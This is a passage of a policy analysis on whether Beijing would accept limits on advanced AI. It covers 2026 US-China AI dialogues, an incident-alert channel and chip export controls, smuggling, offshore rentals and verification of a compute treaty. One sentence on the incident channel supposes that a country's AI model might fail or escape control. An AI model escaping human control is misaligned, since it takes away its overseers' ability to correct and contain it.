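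Reports also disagree about which ministry responded to Amodei. Stan, citing a Global Times report, writes that the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But a few days before the essay, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News links the commerce ministry's remarks to that accusation, which the ministry called groundless, saying Washington was seeking a monopoly of the AI industry. The foreign ministry's own transcript shows that it answered the question about Amodei, so the commerce ministry was probably responding to the FBI's accusation, and the Global Times report may have conflated the two.

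In an essay posted on the same Sunday as the editorial, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reports that he cited the capabilities of technology from American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and said it put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

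McGuire argued that Beijing would want limits once it saw American AI as a profound threat to its security. Chen, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, already describes American AI in nearly those terms. But he proposed speeding up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. That sounds like better defenses at home, with no hint of a treaty that would restrain the Americans.

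### How experts read China's position

The Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers for its report on the essay, and all three were critical. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He argued that Amodei admits a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and so stands to gain from restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, thought that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

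A state newspaper chose these three, so their agreement proves little. Xiao's objection would be much weaker if a government or a neutral scientific body made the same proposal, but Liu's would not. If both countries come to see their AI companies as strategic assets, each will find it harder to open them to inspectors or let them fall behind.

Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai had already analyzed the technical concerns and business interests behind an earlier call by Anthropic for a global pause. They noted that the public and the industry received the idea less warmly than the company had expected.

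Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, sees the problem as practical, since each country wants to ensure that the other cannot cut it off from a technology it needs. If Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" McGuire would answer that China should cooperate because it has no better choice, but Lee's question implies that Beijing would first want to know what it would get in return.

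American specialists disagree about whether China is in the race that a limit would stop. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races", in which the United States pursues AGI while China concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, robots and the rest of its economy. Remler, however, thinks China fell behind because it lacked chips, and that its professed lack of interest in AGI was not a strategic choice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a suspicion, common in Silicon Valley, that China's emphasis on practical uses is a "fake out" for a secret AGI program. According to the newspaper, most insiders believe Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real intentions.

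If Kennedy is right, China would lose little by accepting a ban on superintelligence, but it would not make large concessions to get one. If Remler is right, Beijing knows that it is losing and has a strong motive to stop the race, but also a motive to hide how much it wants to. If China has a secret program, it still expects to win. In all three cases, Beijing might behave in public much as it does now, praising safety and open development while promising nothing specific.

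### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials met in Manhattan on September 20, a few days before Xi's state visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

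Beijing had therefore agreed to discuss AI safety without first getting an answer on chips, which it had been unwilling to do in Geneva. One reason may be that Mythos had made the danger less theoretical. Another is that the same officials were negotiating tariffs and trade restrictions that week and could bring up chips in those talks.

At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"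 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, and the dialogue is not a negotiation about AI far beyond human ability.

Trump told reporters that Saturday that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at one year or more, perhaps two, longer than the eight months his government's own testers measured. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added.

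Trump also said, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". It isn't clear whether he meant the Chinese or his American critics. If he meant the Chinese, he shared the view that a trailing country wants limits and, like Dodge and Hochberg, took this as a reason to refuse them. Either way, his behavior fits the bargaining argument's account of a confident leader. This makes Xi's appeals for safeguards harder to interpret, because Xi could call for restraint without much risk that Trump would accept and hold him to it.

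### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce. "Obviously, we've heard their perspective, they've heard ours," he said, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

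There is no clear public record that the formal round took place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, and officials may have held the dialogue around that meeting without announcing it or publishing a result. Neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, and VOA noted before the summit that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working.

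The Shenzhen summit produced one new understanding, though only in conversation. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks.

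China's account is compatible with Bessent's but more general, and it doesn't mention military operations. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Either side could easily deny or reinterpret an agreement that has no text and that only one of them has described. Beijing may have preferred a vague agreement because the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA.

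At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Trump also told Fox News that week that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant that each country should write its own.

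Meanwhile, Washington was carrying out the part of Amodei's plan that Beijing had objected to. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* suggests a reason for this. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China urgently needed to stop the spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. If she is right, Beijing may be cooperating on AI safety partly to stay on good terms with the one American who can relax the controls. Its cooperation would then be weak evidence that China wants limits on AI. The two Chinese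 scholars quoted by the Global Times also talked mostly about the wider relationship. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted officials to carry out the understandings the leaders had already reached, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wanted Washington to correct the new restrictions.

### Rejected, accepted and never offered

| Limit | Who proposed it to China | Beijing's response |
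|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China alone | The US government imposed them | Rejected them consistently |
| Lead-preserving slowdown | Nobody officially; Amodei described one in public | State media attacked it; the foreign ministry did not address slowing down |
| Freeze, common ceiling or ban | No government | No official answer known |
| Human control of nuclear use | The Biden administration | Accepted in 2024 |
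| Human involvement in major military operations | The Trump administration | Accepted orally, by Bessent's account |
| Incident alerts and exchanges on testing | The Trump administration | Accepted in principle; details unsettled |

China has accepted rules on how it and the United States use AI and on what they tell each other. None of these rules would require a Chinese or American company to delay a model or leave a chip idle, so they do not change the compute gap. For the reason Brookings gave, China's acceptance of them does not show whether it would sign a cap.

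The freeze, the common ceiling and the ban exist only in proposals by researchers, campaigners and a few politicians, so Beijing has not had to decide whether to accept any of them. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but the Trump administration opposes any such measures.

Beijing has given up little so far. Speeches about human control require no sacrifice, and founding an organization in Shanghai brings China influence. Its biggest sacrifice, the decision to buy few of the Nvidia H200 chips on offer, is consistent with preparing for a long race. The incident channel could become a better test of Beijing's intentions than any speech. To use it honestly, each government would have to tell the other when one of its country's models had failed or escaped control, which would be embarrassing and might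 reveal how advanced the model was.

China has not asked for a limit itself, which is also telling. Russia in 1899 and Gorbachev in 1986 both feared losing an arms race, and both proposed to stop it. Beijing could have proposed a cap on training runs or a ban on superintelligence at its three summits with Trump in 2026, in the organization it created or at its annual conference, but as far as is publicly known it has proposed neither. It may expect a refusal or fear that asking would reveal its weakness, but an expected refusal did not stop it from calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons in 1963, when it was much weaker. The simpler explanation is that the Chinese leadership does not yet want the race to stop, either because it still hopes to catch up or because it does not believe that the race leads to superintelligence.

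## Whether chip sales, smuggling and Chinese-made chips would weaken the incentive

Beijing's hope of catching up depends partly on how much computing power Chinese companies can get despite the US controls. They have four sources: chips that Washington licenses for sale, smuggled chips, computing power rented in other countries, and chips made in China. McGuire and Amodei want to shut off as much of this supply as possible. How much each source weakens Beijing's incentive to accept a limit depends on how large it is, how long Beijing can count on it, and whether an inspector could find the chips.

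### Licensed sales

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and agreed to resume them in July, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. Beijing then told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 H20s sat idle as a result.

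Much the same happened with the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Trump approved sales in December 2025 in return for a 25 percent fee. A January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers and required each chip to pass tests in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) calculates that the rule could have allowed up to 2 million sales. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so that many sales would have doubled the stock China had at the end of 2025.

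Only a small share of the AI chips that the United States licensed for sale to China have arrived. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to a House committee release described in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

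CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites unnamed sources who said that, by November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Nvidia's accounts show that it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 4 percent of China's end-2025 stock. The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with the accounts, since 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the sources may have exaggerated. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the committee's records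 list several of the largest orders as "not shipped".

Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped these shipments, without saying why or for how long. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had just resigned over a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him six days later, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026), so the sales may resume, but Chinese planners could hardly rely on them. CNA reports that Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the controls. These cards would give them substantial computing power for running models.

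### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is uncertain because most of the evidence is indirect. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The rest is an estimate of what investigators probably missed. Customs records offer some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

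Other estimates rest on even thinner evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), CNAS put all smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, within a range that Longterm Wiki gives as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Expansión also reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), another research group, simply assumed that in 2026 smugglers would take 4 percent of the chips American companies planned to produce, or 276,000.

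In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. The men allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian front company and diverted at least $510 million of them to China. They allegedly put dummy servers in Supermicro's packaging to deceive inspectors after the real ones had gone, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty. In October prosecutors charged a California dealer, Greg Lui, with using "false paperwork and shipments through third countries" to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. An earlier case against four people involved only hundreds of chips, according to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025).

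One of Lui's purchases works out to about $35,000 per H100, if each server held eight. At that price, the Supermicro and Lui cases together involve roughly 23,000 to 80,000 chips, depending on whether China received only $510 million of the Supermicro servers or all $2.5 billion. That is at most an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Public trade records show even less. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government, corporate and Southeast Asian trade records for restricted chips. In seven months of purchases by universities and research institutes, it found 56 chips worth $1.7 million, according to *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Tom's Hardware). The Financial Times used information from contracts and insiders to estimate that $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in three months of 2025, according to *$1 billion of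 NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* (Engadget).

Smuggling may be getting harder. By October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. In November the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The chips already in China will last for years, but they will matter less if the supply doesn't grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so smuggling would have to grow at that rate to keep its share.

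### Rented compute outside China

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but for several years it appeared legal for them to rent those chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The IFP estimates that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 1 million rented in 2026 make up more than a fifth of the IFP's total for China of 4.6 million H100-equivalents. That total is more than twice Epoch AI's for 2025, partly because it covers a later year and includes compute outside China.

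When the IFP made its forecast, it was still urging Washington to restrict these rentals, which the Commerce Department did on November 16. Its rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data center has already installed, if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

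A rental just under the limit could still be enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit one. At half their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to perform it. A company might also rent from several unconnected data centers, but combining them for one large run would be hard.

The rule might not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law that would let it regulate the practice. The House passed such a bill in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). A data center operator could therefore argue in court that the department had exceeded its authority. If the rule survives,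 Washington can end most large rentals within months, but it cannot end the use of chips already in China.

### Chinese-made chips

Domestic production is Beijing's most reliable source of chips. Washington cannot revoke it but can slow it by restricting chipmaking tools and memory. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, April 2026) announced progress on a bill that would tighten the limits on tools. Some of this year's output also depends on dwindling supplies of foreign memory.

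China's output of AI chips is hard to measure from outside. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000, AI Frontiers reports. Huawei has also brought forward a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to ServerNews. It may still be unable to make the chip in large numbers.

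| Source | Latest estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range or basis | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales of H200-generation chips | About 80,000 in one quarter of 2026 | Nvidia's reported sales, at an assumed $30,000 a chip | Washington, Beijing or Nvidia |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Washington can hinder new supply, but existing chips stay |
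| Rented abroad | 1 million in 2026 | IFP estimate, before the November rule | Washington, within months |
| Made in China | 1.1 million in 2026 | Epoch AI's median for Huawei, scaled up to the country | Washington can only slow it |

### How more chips would change Beijing's prospects

Chips that improve China's prospects in the AI race should weaken its incentive to stop the race. The size of the effect depends on how many chips arrive. If China had received all 879,000 licensed chips by the end of 2025, the American advantage in compute would have been about five to one instead of seven to one. In Gan's model, a change of that size would shorten the time an agreement could last. The roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia sold would have reduced the advantage only to about 6.7 to one.

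Beijing also has to judge how long the supply will continue. Rented compute helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier today, but a government deciding whether it can win a race over several years should give it little weight, because its rival can cut it off. Domestic chips should carry more weight, even though they are slower. The rental ban may therefore lower Beijing's expectations less than the loss of 1 million H100-equivalents suggests, though it still hurts Chinese companies now. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

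Anthropic's *2028* gives the most detailed public account of what tighter controls might achieve. In its first scenario, the United States stops most smuggling, offshore rentals and distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, the United States leaves these routes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a large American lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and offer the best prospects for engagement on safety. It says a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without enough testing.

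The argument about testing is plausible, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports it. But the argument concerns how carefully the two countries would race, and neither scenario includes an agreement to stop or limit AI. Anthropic gives no example of Beijing accepting restrictions on an important technology because it was far behind.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help, and that this weakens the claim that slowing down is too risky for the United States. If that is right, Washington could preserve its lead during a slowdown by restricting China's chip supply while slowing its own companies. It would then have less need for Beijing's consent. This approach would become less effective as China made more of its own chips.

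### What an inspector could not rule out

The source of China's chips also affects what it could do in secret after signing a limit. Licensed chips are relatively easy to trace, because the seller and the Commerce Department know who bought them. Operators of foreign data centers know something about their tenants, although the tenants may rent through intermediaries. Smugglers falsify their records, and outsiders have to estimate how many chips China makes itself.

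Suppose China agrees to declare all the AI chips on its territory as of the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, of which 660,000 were smuggled and 1.34 million were legally imported or made in China. Suppose also that inspectors know the 1.34 million figure exactly. China declares 2 million, and the inspectors visit every site and find them all.

The inspectors have now ruled out the lower half of the smuggling estimates, because at least 660,000 smuggled chips must exist, but they have ruled out nothing above that. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million, China has another 940,000 hidden, almost half as many as it declared. The top of Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 1.6 million, so there was about a 5 percent chance at the start that the true number was higher. Even if the declared sites were inspected perfectly, that chance has now doubled to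 10 percent, provided the declaration itself is no evidence of honesty.

Inspectors would also be unsure how many chips China makes. The two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 600,000 chips, each about three-quarters as fast as an H200. If the declaration used the lower estimate and the higher one was correct, it would omit another 450,000 H100-equivalents. The hidden stock could then be as large as about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, although both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction.

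One-twentieth of the 940,000 chips would be enough to violate the draft agreement. Running at half speed, those 47,000 chips could perform a prohibited 10^24 FLOP training run in about 12 hours. But China would have to power, cool and staff the cluster without attracting attention. Nvidia's spokesman has said that building a data center from smuggled chips is extremely difficult, though Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling. Inspectors might find a hidden cluster by looking for unexplained electricity use and paying whistleblowers, even if they never learned how many chips China had.

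They could also estimate how much computing China's AI services use and compare that with the declaration. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method and estimates that serving Chinese users requires 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, or 431,000 if chips in service are busy 55 percent of the time. Adding 128,000 for training gives about 558,000. If only a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment, the country must own about 2.8 million, close to the 2.7 million that a colleague reached by adding up supplies. But the article treats any share from 10 to 30 percent as plausible, which puts the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million, an even wider range than the one caused by uncertainty about smuggling.

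The Indian Express reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Inspectors might use such patterns to identify undeclared hardware, but they would need access to the weights, which a developer violating an agreement would not publish.

Hidden chips would matter more under an agreement that froze the total number of chips than they do today. Both countries now add chips every year, so a hidden stock of fixed size becomes a smaller share of the total. Under a freeze, that share would stop shrinking. If the agreement also shut down declared training clusters, the hidden chips might be the only ones still training new models.

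This uncertainty reduces Washington's willingness to sign as much as Beijing's. Even a Chinese government that had decided to comply could not prove that it had declared all its chips, and might not know how many its companies had bought illegally. The United States would then demand more intrusive inspections, which Coe and Vaynman show can prevent a deal. An amnesty might help, because Chinese companies would be more likely to declare smuggled chips if Washington promised not to punish them or confiscate the hardware. But American prosecutors would have to drop their cases, and smugglers would learn that a treaty could legalize what they had done.

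### Whether the controls backfire

Critics of the export controls say the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Some US officials apparently agreed. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they approved the H200 partly because they hoped access to American chips would slow China's drive for independence. If the controls do speed up domestic production, China will replace chips that Washington can cut off with chips that it can't, and in the long run Beijing will have less reason to accept a limit.

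China's reaction to the H200 suggests that chip sales would not slow that drive. Beijing restricted imports, considered requiring companies to buy a set proportion of domestic chips with each H200, and later wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors. Anthropic adds that China's main chip subsidies began years before the controls. However, Beijing was responding after three years of American restrictions, and it might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia if Washington had never imposed them.

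The controls can also increase distrust, as the commerce ministry's threat of countermeasures after the November rule suggests. Even if a shortage of chips at its companies makes a government want a limit more, it may be less willing to sign one with the country that caused the shortage.

A second argument for sales is that dependence gives Washington leverage. But chips already delivered keep working for years, so a threat to stop sales affects only the future growth of China's computing power. Rented compute gives much more leverage because its owner can switch it off. In November Washington moved to end most large rentals without publicly asking for anything on AI limits in return. It could still offer licenses under the rule as a concession later. Two of China's supplies of American compute have now shrunk within a few days, which should strengthen Beijing's preference for domestic chips.

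### Chips in exchange for a limit

If Beijing wants chips more than it wants to stop the race, offering them might persuade it to accept a verified limit. The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement is based on this exchange. China would get access to chips, which it has asked for since the Geneva talks, and the United States would get some oversight in return for hardware that China might otherwise smuggle or make itself.

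The two governments have already bargained over chips, though not in exchange for limits on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the H20 in July 2025, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", referring to China's agreement to ship more rare earths, as Greenbot's *U.S. clears Nvidia to resume AI chip shipments to China* reports. But such an offer only works if China wants the chips. A month later Beijing told its companies not to buy the H20, and it has let in only a small share of the H200s on offer. It would probably ask for Nvidia's newest chips, chipmaking equipment or a lasting end to export controls in return for accepting limits on AI, and Washington would be more reluctant to give any of these.

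Security features that would make the exchange safe for Washington could make Beijing less willing to accept it. The Chip Security Act would require chips to verify their location, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a measure against smuggling. Nvidia has already built software that can verify a chip's location. Such chips would be much easier for inspectors to count, but Beijing was reportedly worried that even ordinary H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States on their way to China. It might trust a location feature only if Chinese engineers had helped design it.

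Washington would also have to decide how many chips to sell. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow exports only while the United States had at least ten times China's compute. That would work like a freeze run by Washington, in which China could buy chips but never catch up. AI Frontiers prefers a ratio of eight or nine to one and estimates that the present ratio is between nine and 12. If Epoch AI's estimate of about seven to one is right, neither proposal would allow any sales. The two countries would therefore argue over how many chips China was owed, because of the same uncertainty about compute that makes an inspector's job harder.

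Another drawback of offering China chips in return for accepting limits is that it could keep them if it later left the agreement, and would then be in a better position to race. Installing the chips only at monitored sites and delivering them gradually would limit what it could gain. The United States could also let China rent compute in a third country, because it could later cut off access. China would dislike that, but might accept a mixture of chips and rented compute. By the logic of Stafford and Trager's model, it would need some chips of its own to be confident that the United States would keep its side of the bargain.

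### Chip policy and Beijing's positions since 2025

If a shortage of chips made China want limits on AI, its interest should have grown when the United States tightened its export controls and faded when the United States loosened them. If trust mattered more, the opposite should have happened.

| Period | US chip policy and supply | Beijing's position on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | Washington blocks the H20, then clears it | Li Qiang proposes a world AI organization and complains about chip shortages |
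| August–November 2025 | Beijing discourages purchases of the H20 | Xi promotes the organization at APEC |
| December 2025–May 2026 | Washington opens sales of the H200, but none arrive | The May summit apparently produces no agreement on a dialogue |
| July–October 2026 | The first H200s arrive | Beijing launches its organization and agrees to a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts rentals and Nvidia stops H200 shipments | Beijing threatens countermeasures; Xi agrees orally to human involvement in major military operations, according to Bessent |

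The two columns show no clear link between American chip policy and Beijing's cooperation. Beijing agreed to the dialogue while American chips were arriving, which fits the view that access encourages cooperation. But looser rules in December 2025 had led to no similar agreement by May, and in November Xi remained cooperative days after Washington tightened the rules. Beijing never proposed or accepted a cap on AI development during the two years, so its position on the most important question did not change with chip policy.

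Even a clearer pattern would be hard to interpret. Washington's decisions changed faster than China's chip supply, because Beijing blocked most of the licensed chips and smuggling and rentals continued. Chinese planners may also have ignored reversals they expected to be temporary. Other events could explain the September agreement, including the alarm over Mythos, negotiations over tariffs and rare earths, and Xi's state visit. The November crackdown followed a scandal at Nvidia and months of pressure from Congress, so its timing had little to do with AI diplomacy.

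Beijing's motives would be clearer if Washington directly offered it chips in return for a limit on AI. Washington has sold chips for money and for rare earths, but it has never publicly made that offer. Beijing's response, especially on inspections, would show whether it wants chips to win the AI race or would accept them as compensation for ending it.
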